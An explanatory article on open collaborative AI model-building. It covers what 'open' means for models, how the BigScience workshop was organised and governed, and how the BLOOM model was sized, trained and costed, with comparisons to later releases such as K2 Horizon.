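# Open collaborative AI model-building: BigScience, its successors, and the safety and governance of open release

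## What "open" and "collaborative" mean for an AI model

In open collaborative model-building, people from many organisations, often volunteers, academics and public bodies, build large AI models together and let anyone download the result. The best-known case is BigScience, a research workshop that ran from 2021 to 2022 and whose participants trained the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM. Other volunteer groups, universities and state-funded institutes have since built their own models, and companies have released many more that they built alone. People call all of these models "open", but the word conflates what the makers release with who takes part in the making. The two are separate, since a company can publish every file of a model it built alone, and a large group of volunteers can publish only part of what went into theirs.

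### Weights, training and FLOP

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Pretraining gives the weights their values. The program starts with random numbers, predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the most resource-intensive stage of development. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during pretraining. Fine-tuning is later training that uses far fewer resources and changes how the existing model behaves, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions.

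K2 Horizon, a family of six models, gives a sense of the sizes. Its maker is the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which belongs to Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). According to the institute's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the largest model has about 375 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes. IFM pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens. The last round of fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, about 2 per cent as many.

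Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the correction. The largest K2 Horizon model uses only about 23.6 billion of its weights on any one token, so pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A smaller K2 Horizon model has less than a tenth as many weights, 32 billion, but uses all of them on every token. Training it on 22 trillion tokens took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as the largest model.

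### What the makers release

An outsider who has only a model's weights can run it and fine-tune it. The training code shows how the model was trained, checkpoints saved during training let researchers study when an ability appeared, and the training data lets people look up what the model learned from. Developers release these in various combinations, and several groups have tried to define which combinations count as "open".

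The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open source AI in 2024. It rests on four freedoms, which the OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* lists as to use, study, modify and share a system. The definition is a pass-or-fail test. As Linåker and colleagues summarise it, developers must release the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, under open-source licences.

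The Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes according to which pieces of their code, data and documentation the developers released under open licences. The researcher Irene Solaiman proposed an even looser scheme, a gradient of six steps from fully closed to fully open. Each step is a different method of release with its own drawbacks and benefits, and no step is right for every system.

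These schemes treat training data differently. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and code and describes the training data but keeps the data private. Under OSI's definition, the model can still count as open source AI if the description is detailed enough. Under the Model Openness Framework, the model is incomplete without the data, though it can still earn a lower class. On Solaiman's gradient, which has no pass threshold, it sits somewhere towards the open end.

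RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, calls data the inevitable sticking point in attempts to apply the term "open source" to AI. The case for accepting a description of the training data in place of the data itself is mostly practical. Much training text belongs to other people or contains personal details, so a developer may be allowed to describe it but not to release it. The case against is that nobody can search the data if they only have a description. The web records in *TxT360 v2*, one of the data sets behind K2 Horizon, include the address of the original page, the time of collection, and the page's location in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. An outsider can use these to check whether a particular article or website was included. Few people have the 10²⁴ FLOP of compute needed to rebuild the model from the data, so for most users the value of released data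 lies in being able to inspect it.

Some researchers would drop the single threshold for openness. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Mark Surman and his co-authors describe a framework that grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, builders and policy specialists. It assesses data, code, weights and documentation separately, and deliberately prescribes no correct level of openness. They also argue that nobody can judge a model's safety from its weights alone, because the safeguards and setting around it matter as much. Assessing each component is more precise than a yes or no, but less useful against what critics call openwashing, the marketing of models under restrictive licences as "open source", because a company can always point to the component it did release.

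Two plainer terms avoid most of the dispute over what counts as open. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its makers withhold everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either its training data or a way to rebuild that data.

### How full a "fully open" release is

MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026 as fully open, with weights, code, training data and methodology for all six models. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, checked the release the next day. All six models carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, commercially or otherwise. But the pretraining and mid-training data sets linked from the model pages could not be accessed, although IFM described the data, recipe and code as public on the page for the 7-billion-parameter model. IFM did not claim this for the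 largest model. On the page for a compressed version of that model, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, it wrote that the final checkpoint was out and that the other checkpoints, the data and the training code "will be released".

They largely kept the promise. By November, *K2-Horizon* listed 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. Four of the models were trained on the same 22-trillion-token collection, and two pairs of them on identical batches, so researchers can compare models that differ in little except size or design. For the stages after pretraining, IFM published the programs that produced the data but not the data itself. Anyone who wants it has to generate it again, and is unlikely to get exactly the same text. K2 Horizon is still fully open in the sense given above, because that only requires a way to rebuild the data.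 But the public record is thinner for these later stages, which shape much of how a model behaves towards its users. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that compares models, can show this difference because it has separate entries for the data behind the base model and the data behind the version that people use.

MBZUAI also calls K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in history, but that depends on how much a developer must publish for a model to count as fully open. AI World singles out Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, the Swiss model Apertus and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 for having much broader published training recipes than most open models. IFM's own model page lists Nemotron 3 Ultra at 550 billion parameters and the largest K2 Horizon model at 375 billion. If Nvidia's recipe is complete enough to count as fully open, Nemotron 3 Ultra is the larger fully open release.

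Full openness is rare among the best-known models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none shipped the data recipe that OSI's definition asks for. Next to this result, the report prints ten points as "the OSI definition", but they come from OSI's older definition of open-source software. They cover matters such as free redistribution, access to source code and no discrimination against fields of endeavour, and none concerns training data. The data requirement comes from OSI's 2024 definition of open-source AI, which accepts sufficiently detailed information about the data in place of the data itself. If Mozilla applied that test, its finding means that none of the sixteen releases even described its data in enough detail, which is a stronger result than none of them publishing the data.

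The result also covers only sixteen models. In the introduction to the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The description fits Apertus, which the Swiss AI Initiative built. His praise is consistent with the finding only if Apertus was not among the sixteen, or if Mozilla judged that its data release fell short of a full recipe. The first explanation seems more likely. Tech.eu, reporting on the study, names Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 among the strongest models assessed, which suggests that Mozilla chose models for their prominence and capability. Tech.eu also calls the Swiss release unusual. K2 Horizon came out after the analysis, so it could not have been included. The finding therefore shows that the developers of the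 most prominent open models have so far not released the full recipe for their data, but not that fully open models do not exist.

In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative notes that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report carried a licence it approves, but warns that these models do not necessarily meet its AI definition.

### Who takes part in the making

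None of these scales measures participation, so a single firm could reach the top of every one without letting outsiders contribute.

Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, define open collaboration as a coordinated process of production among individuals who draw on a publicly available commons and release what they produce back into it. The definition covers direct collaboration, in which people work together on a shared goal, and indirect collaboration, which is mainly reusing what others have shared. It is broad enough that a student who downloads a company's model, fine-tunes it for Swahili and uploads the result is collaborating with that company, even if the two never communicate.

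This definition understates how much the timing of collaboration matters for control. In the projects that Linåker and colleagues studied, collaboration was selective and concentrated in the early stages, then broadened after release. Most open language models follow what they call a "develop-then-release" pattern, with very little outside involvement before the weights are released. By then the makers have chosen the languages, data and design, and anyone who fine-tunes the model inherits those choices. According to figures from Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, cited by the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads. Many people therefore build on decisions made by a small number of teams.

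This is a reason to keep a separate name, "community project", for efforts in which people outside the host organisation take part before release. The host organisation is the one that supplies the staff, computers or platform. BigScience was a community project coordinated by Hugging Face. Marin is another, and its organisers run it as an "open lab", where the research is visible from the first day and outsiders can propose changes through the same public review that open-source programmers use. The distinction can blur, since a company might ask a few outside experts to test a model before launch, but it works for most real cases.

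| Who makes the model | Weights not released | Weights only | Weights and part of the data | Weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation's own staff | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | – | K2 Horizon (IFM) |
| Outsiders too, before release | A collectively trained model whose weights no participant holds | – | BLOOM (BigScience), with some uses forbidden | Marin |

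Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the clearest example of an open-weight model. Anyone with enough hardware can run it, but the public cannot examine its training data. Moonshot published the weights under its own licence on 27 July 2026, according to Future AGI, a software vendor that lists such releases. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than seven times as many as the largest K2 Horizon model.

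The left-hand column covers two very different cases. OpenAI has the weights of GPT-6 Astra and keeps them private. In some designs for training a model across many people's computers, each participant has only a fragment of the weights, so nobody can download the model, not even the people who collaborated to make it.

BLOOM and K2 Horizon differ on both questions. Anyone can inspect far more of K2 Horizon's training data than of BLOOM's. K2 Horizon's Apache 2.0 licence also allows use for any purpose, while BLOOM's licence forbids a list of harmful uses, which alone would make it fail OSI's test. But IFM's own staff decided what K2 Horizon would learn from, whereas BLOOM's contributors joined while those decisions were still open. Linåker and colleagues put the number of BLOOM contributors at more than 1,000, from some 250 organisations.

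## How BigScience was organised

### From a conversation to a computing grant

BigScience grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI is the French body responsible for high-performance computing, and IDRIS is the national centre that operates the Jean Zay supercomputer for CNRS, France's public research organisation. In *BigScience*, a retrospective by participants, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) recall that the three first discussed what Jean Zay's nearly 2,700 GPUs, the processors used to train large models, could do for AI research. The three soon settled on training a language model of around 100 billion parameters.

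At the time, companies trained most models of that size in private, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the technology could hurt most. Even academics who could use OpenAI's GPT-3 had no access to its training data or checkpoints, so they could not answer many basic questions about its biases and limits. In BigScience's *Introduction*, the founders proposed copying particle physics, where open collaborations at CERN build large instruments that the whole field uses.

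According to BigScience's month-by-month history, the group applied in February 2021 for 5 million GPU hours on Jean Zay. That is roughly eleven weeks' use of the whole machine. BigScience's *Founding members* lists Hugging Face, several French academic laboratories, GENCI and IDRIS as having helped to write the application. GENCI then awarded the grant, so the public bodies were partners in the project as well as its funders. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) estimates that the grant was worth €3 million, while *Open-Source Language AI Challenges Big Tech's Models* (2022), a *Nature* news story reposted by Machine Learning Times, puts it at US$7 million.

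The founders opened the project to researchers abroad soon after they applied. Once it had more than 200 participants, they organised it as a one-year research workshop, which BigScience's *Short history* describes as one of the most inclusive and flexible structures available. According to BigScience's *Kick off event April 28th 2021*, the workshop opened online with two identical two-hour sessions for different time zones. Participants then had about ten and a half months to design a model and assemble its training data before the main training run began on 11 March 2022. They held their closing workshop on 27 May, while the model was still training. The run ended on 6 July, and Hugging Face announced the release of BLOOM on 12 July 2022.

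### Who could join

BigScience admitted only people from academic or industrial research organisations whose job included publishing research, and people whose professional expertise was relevant to the social side of the project. It had no mentoring programme and told anyone who wanted to learn about AI to sign up for public events instead. In this respect it was closer to a scientific conference than to an open-source software project, where anyone can usually submit a change without naming an employer.

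The organisers also recruited participants by listing grassroots organisations, advocacy groups, national libraries and universities, chosen for their location and expertise, and contacting them while the project's goals and approach were still open. Akiki and colleagues say this early contact was meant to avoid "helicopter research", in which a few well-funded institutions build resources for other people's languages and keep all the control and ownership. For the same reason, the organisers looked for chairs from varied backgrounds and asked individual participants what would make it easier for them to serve as chairs. They also accepted research that did not contribute to BLOOM. Groups working on biomedical data and historical texts eventually became separate projects.

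Everyone who joined BigScience became an adviser by default. *Working Groups*, the shared document in which participants signed up for tasks, describes this as a light commitment to read a newsletter every two weeks and offer advice. Those who wanted to do more added their names to a working group's member list.

### The working groups and their chairs

The project started with 10 proposed working groups and ended with 30. Some worked on the model's architecture, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or the engineering of the training run. Others found and prepared training data, designed tests, measured the project's carbon footprint or studied the law. Anyone could propose a new group by copying a template into the shared document and filling in at least the group's scope. The organisers encouraged people to join several groups so that information would travel between them.

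Each group had at least one chair, and often three or four. Chairs coordinated the work, organised decisions, wrote regular summaries, kept an introduction for newcomers up to date and enforced the code of conduct. If nobody else was active, they also had to complete a basic version of the group's task themselves. For the data groups, the example given was downloading text from Common Crawl. This rule protected the project in case too few volunteers turned up. It would still have text to train on, though this would be the kind of convenient web data the founders wanted to improve on.

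The organisers described the choice of chairs as bottom-up, with limits. People volunteered, and existing chairs had a say on additional ones. If nobody volunteered, the working group for workshop organisation approached people with suitable skills. The same group voted when a choice between candidates was needed. Wolf in particular could ask people not to become chairs, or to step down, if they seemed to be contributing too little for the role. Under the rules, the project's practical success took priority over any individual's wish to be a chair. The rules also included a warning about "a certain degree of arbitrariness".

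### How the groups made decisions

Most discussion took place in writing, so that people in any time zone could follow it. Participants wrote in Hugging Face's company Slack, where they had guest accounts, and in comment threads on shared documents. Everyone could read the documents by default, but only a group's members could edit them. Programmers settled many technical questions on GitHub, where they proposed and reviewed changes to the code. All the group chairs met by video every two weeks, and the whole project met for six live events. Akiki and colleagues found that live meetings remained important for communicating anything nuanced, although they were hard to arrange across continents.

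The groups decided by consensus. Before moving forward, they had to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by the decision or had relevant expertise. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) distinguishes this from unanimity. Discussion continued until the group had dealt with all major objections, but some members could still prefer another option. The hard cases involved several groups with different priorities, such as setting the timetable for the whole project. The groups usually kept discussing these until they agreed, but in a few cases the participants asked another core organiser to "make a call".

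Above the groups stood a set of committees. Their formal powers, which BigScience laid down in its organisation document, were quite different from what their names suggest:

- The Scientific Steering Committee contained every participant, about 260 people at the time. It could propose directions and comment on anything, but its advice was not binding.
- The Organisation Committee, which ran the events and the shared tasks, consisted of the working groups. Participants who wanted more than an advisory role therefore had to join one.
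- The Public Infrastructure Steering Committee consisted of stakeholders in the Jean Zay supercomputer. It could veto the Organisation Committee's decisions about how the project used the machine and what data passed through it, if two-thirds of the committee voted to do so.

The veto was meant to keep the project within the rules for public infrastructure and ensure that it benefited the other communities that Jean Zay serves. It did not cover the choice of chairs, the ethical charter or the licence. But the training data had to go through Jean Zay, so in principle the committee could have blocked any data set the groups chose for BLOOM. Akiki and colleagues do not mention the veto in their retrospective, and it may never have mattered in practice.

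Access rules for the supercomputer, Jean Zay, also limited participation. BigScience's *On the collaborative task and the compute facilities usage* explains that only selected individuals could have accounts, partly because the machine accepts connections only from fixed internet addresses. National restrictions also applied. A member of the engineering group could therefore help plan the training run without being able to start a job on the machine.

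### The ethical charter

The organisers wanted participants from many disciplines and countries to agree on what the project stood for, and proposed writing this down together in a charter. Its purposes were to let contributors commit to a set of values, individually and as a group; to give people drafting more specific documents, such as the licence and the data governance rules, a common starting point; and to promote those values to other researchers.

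Drafting took months. Participants began by collecting values in a shared document, then alternated live meetings every two weeks with written comments. The live meetings mattered because people became emotional when they debated definitions of things they cared about. Few people took part until there was a draft to react to. Specialists in applied ethics and law made the final revision, and participants adopted the text through a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues concede that the questionnaire left less room for nuance, but it reached collaborators who had no time for ethical discussions. They do not report how many people answered, so it is hard to tell how broad the agreement was. Anyone who disagreed with one of the values had a right to object.

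The charter names five intrinsic values, which BigScience considers worth having for their own sake: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. It also names extrinsic values, which are means to the intrinsic ones and can change over time. For instance, interdisciplinary work is a means to inclusivity, and building a multilingual model is a means to diversity.

The charter does not rank its five values. According to Jernite and colleagues, the Western traditions of virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology suited the project badly because each works towards a single definition of what is valuable. They turned instead to the Confucian idea of harmony, in which conflicting values can coexist and people with opposing views work towards a balance. This probably made the charter easier to adopt, since nobody had to give up a value, but it also made the charter less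 useful for settling disputes. For example, openness and responsibility conflict on whether to release the model freely, and the charter calls only for an open release that takes the risks into account. It leaves the details to the model's documentation and licence.

BigScience addressed legal obligations separately, because its participants lived under different laws and handled text from all over the world. In January 2022 the project's legal scholars and New York University's law faculty held a week-long "hackathon". Law graduates studying for a master's degree answered questions the working groups had raised over the preceding months about copyright, licensing, research exceptions, privacy and prohibited content. They covered nine jurisdictions, including Brazil, China, Japan and South Africa, and published their answers as a playbook for other researchers.

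### How many people took part

More than 1,200 people registered with BigScience and received access to its communication channels. Akiki and colleagues could identify 365 of them, about three in ten, as direct contributors to something the project released. The 308 contributors whose locations they mapped lived in 38 countries.

365 is probably a little low as a count of the people who influenced the result, since someone can change a group's mind in a meeting without leaving a trace in the code or the data. Far fewer people did the heaviest work. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the scientific paper on the model, credits hundreds of people by task but names only 35 as major contributors.

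The number of countries is hard to check. Akiki and colleagues' list has 29 entries, including Hong Kong and Puerto Rico, but omits the United States, even though they say the largest group of participants came from there.

Other sources give different totals. The headline of VentureBeat's *NLP needs to be open*, published while the project was still planning its model, gives 500 researchers. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) gives more than 1,000 participants in June 2022. GENCI's *Bloom* (2022), a news item about an award for the project, gives more than 1,200 researchers from 38 countries.

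| Source | People | Countries | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience, organisation document | about 260 | – | Everyone who had joined by then |
| VentureBeat | 500 | – | Researchers in the project |
| BigScience, ethical charter | over 900 | 50 | "Researchers and communities" |
| Jernite and colleagues | over 1,000 | 60 | Participants |
| Hugging Face | over 1,000 | over 70 | Researchers involved, from more than 250 institutions |
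| Akiki and colleagues, registrations | over 1,200 | – | People with access to the channels |
| Akiki and colleagues, contributions | 365 | 38 | People with a traceable contribution; countries of residence for 308 of them |
| GENCI | over 1,200 | 38 | Researchers in the project |

Much of the variation in these counts comes from their dates, because the project kept growing until near its end. The rest comes from differences in who was counted. Totals of 50 or more countries seem to cover everyone who signed up, while the 38 covers only contributors whose residence Akiki and colleagues could establish. GENCI combined the largest count of people with the smallest count of countries, although the two counts cover different groups. Linåker and colleagues' count of contributors closely matches the one in Hugging Face's announcement. If it comes from there, it includes people who were involved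 in any way, and is about three times the number who demonstrably contributed.

### What participants and organisers thought of it

At the end of the project the organisers surveyed the participants and received 24 answers. Respondents rated the project very highly overall, and most thought it had met almost all of its goals. Nearly 70 per cent, or about 17 people, said they would join a follow-up. These results are weak evidence of what the typical participant thought. The respondents were about 2 per cent of those who registered, and even if all of them were among the 365 traceable contributors, they would be under 7 per cent of that group. People who had lost interest or left in frustration were also less likely to reply.

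The complaints are more informative because they come from people who otherwise viewed the project favourably. Respondents rated communication as very good within their own group but much worse between groups. Those who joined late had trouble navigating the many channels and groups. Some criticised the dominance of English, which the project was meant to counter. When asked what they would change, most said they would have liked to join earlier and to have had more funding and "a bit more steering".

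The organisers had reached similar conclusions about steering. In their retrospective, Akiki and colleagues describe several trade-offs they think the project could have handled better.

BigScience never became a legal entity. Founding one would have taken too long, and the informal arrangement let company employees take part without the formal approval from their managers that a consortium would have required. But the lack of a legal partner made it harder to join for employees of companies whose legal departments have a strong say over what staff do. Without a legal entity, the project also could not raise money or hire anyone. It had funds only for computing, so it could not cover other expenses, such as data licences, or pay contributors. People worked on the project because they supported its goals or hoped for training, contacts, a co-authored paper or a job, and they fitted the work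 around other deadlines.

The grant of computing time set a deadline for preparing the training data. Ideally, the groups would have first agreed on rules for governing data, then looked for sources, then prepared and analysed the text, and then revised the rules based on what they found. Because of the deadline, they did much of this in parallel, "with more or less success". This was a serious drawback for a project whose founders objected to companies training models before considering such questions. The groups did consider them before training, but sometimes had to act before resolving them.

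The project's openness also made planning harder. Nobody knew in advance how many people would join or what they could do, and the organisers kept the goals flexible so that newcomers could shape them. Two Hugging Face employees, one full-time and one part-time, worked as programme managers to coordinate the project's parts. Akiki and colleagues strongly recommend that future projects put significant resources into such roles early on.

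### Was BigScience run by its community?

Jernite and colleagues call BigScience a "community-driven" project, but the French institution GENCI wrote that Hugging Face had "orchestrated" the work. In *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, the French research organisation CNRS credited Hugging Face with launching the project. In CNRS News' *Bigscience* (2022), Claire Gardent, a CNRS researcher on the steering committee, said the company coordinated it and did a significant part of the engineering.

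There is good evidence that participants shaped the project. They could start groups on subjects that the founders had not planned for, and they helped draft the charter. Some important choices were still open when they arrived. For example, the organisers had not decided whether anyone could download the model or only researchers with a login, and they left that decision to the responsible group. People from outside Hugging Face also held senior positions. Angela Fan, a researcher at Facebook, was one of the three chairs of the organisation group.

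Hugging Face staff were nevertheless present at most of the points where decisions were made. One version of the *Working Groups* document, whose lists of chairs changed over time, names Yacine Jernite as head of the whole data effort and Victor Sanh as co-head of the modelling work, both from the company's science team. Wolf was general chair of the workshop and one of four chairs of the group that prepared the policies for sharing the model. The discussions took place on the company's Slack.

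The most important evidence is an admission by the organisers. Consensus was often too slow for a project with fixed deadlines, and Akiki and colleagues write that Hugging Face often solved this problem by "dedicating some resources". They add that it is "far from certain" that the project would otherwise have accomplished what it did, but they do not say what the resources were. If Hugging Face staff mainly finished work that volunteers had left undone, the community still made the decisions and the company carried them out. If staff also chose between options when the groups could not agree, the company was governing in those cases. The second sometimes happened, because on a few occasions a core organiser "made a call", though at participants' request. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who helped run BigScience, several of them Hugging Face employees, and they do not list the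 decisions concerned.

On this evidence, "community-driven" fairly describes how BigScience set much of its agenda, but "community-run" is an overstatement. Akiki and colleagues estimate that the engineering group, a few modelling groups and some filtering of an existing web corpus would have been enough to train a multilingual model. Hugging Face and its French partners could probably have produced one without most of the 1,200 participants, though it would have missed the project's aims of inclusion and responsibility. The participants, however, could not have finished BLOOM without these hosts, because they had no budget, no staff and, for the most part, no access to the supercomputer.

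## What BigScience built: the BLOOM model, its cost and its results

BLOOM has the same basic design as OpenAI's GPT-3. It has 176 billion parameters, and its training text covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience also released five smaller versions, with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The designers had a fixed amount of time on a supercomputer, and how they chose to use it shaped much of BLOOM's design.

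### Fitting a model to the budget

For the main training run, BigScience had 18 weeks on a section of Jean Zay with 52 nodes, each containing eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains how the project's architecture group used this allocation to choose a model size. The group kept four nodes as spares, which left 384 GPUs and 1,161,216 GPU hours. It assumed that each GPU would perform 100 trillion useful operations per second, and subtracted a margin for downtime. This gave a compute budget of about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 23 per cent more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

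A fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. To find the best split, the group trained a series of small models, plotted how their prediction error fell as compute increased, and extended the curve. This gave an estimate of 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens. The group treated this as an upper limit on size, because training on so few tokens would have included very little text in the rarer languages. It decided on 300 to 400 billion tokens instead. At six operations per parameter per token, the budget then allowed 160 to 200 billion parameters.

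Within that range, the group chose the model's shape by speed. It timed 20 candidates on the actual hardware and picked one with 70 layers and 176 billion parameters, which ran about 3 per cent faster than a deeper model of nearly the same size.

### What the small experiments settled

Comparing designs at full size was too expensive, so the group trained models of 1.3 billion parameters, mostly on 112 billion tokens each, and measured their accuracy on 27 English tasks without giving them any examples. Random guessing would score 33.3 per cent. Other BigScience researchers compared broader types of model at 6.7 billion parameters. They found that models trained to predict the next token did best immediately after pretraining, so BLOOM used that approach.

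The most useful result concerned how a model tracks word order. ALiBi, a method that weakens the connection between two tokens as the distance between them grows, scored 43.7 per cent, against 41.7 per cent for the usual method. A newer activation function, SwiGLU, did slightly better than the standard GELU, but the group kept GELU because SwiGLU seemed slower. They later found that an awkward choice of layer size caused most of the slowdown, and recommended SwiGLU for future models.

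In one case the group knowingly chose a less accurate design, adding a normalisation step near the model's input that reduced accuracy from 43.5 to 42.2 per cent. The step had made an earlier trial model of 104 billion parameters more stable. The engineers had spent months on that trial, which Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes as "a complete failure". Float16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent values above about 65,000, probably caused the instability. For BLOOM the engineers switched to bfloat16, which has a far larger range but less precision, and the instability went away. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues acknowledge in the main BLOOM paper that this switch may have made the extra step unnecessary.

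Multilingual training also lowered scores in English. A small model trained on 13 languages scored 38.6 per cent on the English tasks, against 41.7 per cent for one trained only on English. It is uncertain how well any of these results carry over to a model more than 100 times larger. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues cite later research that found a change in models' internal behaviour above 6.7 billion parameters.

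### The training run

BLOOM was far too large for one GPU, and each copy occupied 48, according to *tr11 176B ML*, the BigScience engineers' public notes on the training run. The engineers divided the layers into 12 groups and split the arithmetic for each group among four GPUs. Eight copies trained in parallel on different text and combined their corrections after every step. At full speed, a step covered 4.2 million tokens and took about 105 seconds.

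One or two GPUs failed in a typical week. Spare nodes replaced them automatically, and the program saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash erased little work. Shortages of disk space and a software bug caused longer stops of five to ten hours. The bug made the program freeze while it was loading text to test the model. An engineer who uses the GitHub name stas00 (2022) wrote that a colleague had traced the freeze to a fault in PyTorch, the underlying software, that its developers had supposedly fixed. The team changed how the program loaded the test text but not the training text, because the same change there would have slowed the run. The team was already training with the new code when it asked for a review.

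Much of the remaining work was routine supervision. A script checked every hour that the run was active or in the queue, and sent an email if it was neither, so that the person on call could restart it. The engineers had no administrator rights on Jean Zay and could not stop jobs a colleague had started, so they had the program check for a particular file before each step, and save its work and quit if the file was there.

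Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training effort and paid for all the infrastructure except Jean Zay's computing time. These contributions were at least part of the unspecified "resources" the company used to keep the project on schedule. Engineers from Microsoft and Nvidia, which had developed the main training software, also spent weeks helping.

The run used 1,082,990 GPU hours, equal to 384 GPUs for about 117 days. That is nearly the whole period from March to July, so the figure includes the interruptions. At the full speed given in the notes, training on the same number of tokens would have taken about 106 days, so failures, slow early steps and other delays took up only about a tenth of the time. Meta lost much more time when it trained OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size, a few months earlier. Lockwood calculates in *OPT-175B* that Meta's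 run was productive for only 52 to 59 per cent of its duration.

Outsiders could follow BLOOM's training as it happened. BigScience's code repository, *Research workshop on large language models*, contains links to the training scripts, a diary of problems and a log that the project updated every hour. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists the BLOOM diary among the few public logbooks from which other engineers can learn to deal with unstable training. Meta also published a logbook for OPT-175B, so a company working alone can be open about its failures.

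### Too many parameters for the text

BigScience trained BLOOM on 366 billion tokens. The standard estimate of its training compute is therefore:

6 × 176 billion parameters × 366 billion tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Dividing this by the GPU hours gives about 99 trillion useful operations per GPU per second, almost exactly what the architecture group had assumed. GENCI quotes a higher figure, 156 trillion, which is for the fastest configuration and includes calculations that the GPUs repeated to save memory.

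BLOOM was trained on about 2.1 tokens per parameter. During its training, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla study. They concluded that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, and they recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues calculate that following this ratio on BigScience's budget would have meant about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

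| Model or recommendation | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience's own curve, for its budget | 392 | 165 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 366 | 2.1 |
| Chinchilla, for BigScience's budget | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| K2 Horizon, 32-billion model | 32 | 22,000 | 690 |

The Chinchilla result implies that BigScience could have trained a better model, less than a third as large, for the same money. A smaller model also needs fewer GPUs to run. BLOOM's weights take up 329 gigabytes, slightly more than four of the GPUs that trained it can hold, while a 50-billion-parameter model in the same format would fit on two. BigScience wanted researchers with modest means to use its model, so the extra size was arguably a bigger loss than the lower accuracy.

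Still, the group had moved in the right direction. Out of concern for rare languages, it chose a smaller model and more text than its own curve recommended. The curve was misleading partly because the group had not adjusted the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the corrections during training, in the way Hoffmann and colleagues later advised.

Le Scao, Wang and colleagues also argue that they could hardly have followed the Chinchilla advice even if they had known it, because good multilingual text was scarce. The project's corpus, ROOTS, contained about 341 billion tokens, so training on a trillion would have meant going through it about three times. Launay (2022), who helped supervise the architecture work, drew the same lesson in a talk: "We are gonna need a bigger dataset!" This is an argument against shrinking the model all the way to 50 billion parameters, but there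 were sizes in between. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on nearly two passes through ROOTS would have needed about as much compute as BLOOM. Whether it would have been better depends on how much a model gains from training on the same text a second time.

Rare languages are not a strong reason to use 176 billion parameters either. In the group's small-scale tests, models with under one billion parameters got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training. The largest model tested, with about 6 billion, improved steadily in every language.

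By the time the Chinchilla study appeared, BigScience could train its model for longer but could no longer change the model's size without starting again. According to Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text in response to the study. The engineers instead wrote in their notes that they kept training because the project still had computing time left. They also recorded that the first pass ended at 325 billion tokens, which would make the repeated part about 41 billion. In either case, the addition was small compared with what the study recommended.

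### The carbon footprint

Luccioni and colleagues estimated the emissions from training BLOOM, and the main BLOOM paper summarises their results. They arrived at about 81 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, a unit that expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect:

- 25 tonnes from the electricity that the training computation consumed, 433 megawatt-hours;
- 45 tonnes from the idle consumption of the equipment and the computing cluster;
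- 11 tonnes from manufacturing the equipment.

GENCI's announcement gives "just 25 tonnes", which covers only the electricity for training. Most published figures for other models also cover only that, so 25 tonnes is the right number for comparisons, but 81 tonnes is closer to the run's actual emissions. Neither figure includes the project's trial runs, evaluations and other computing. The final run accounted for about 37 per cent of BigScience's emissions on Jean Zay.

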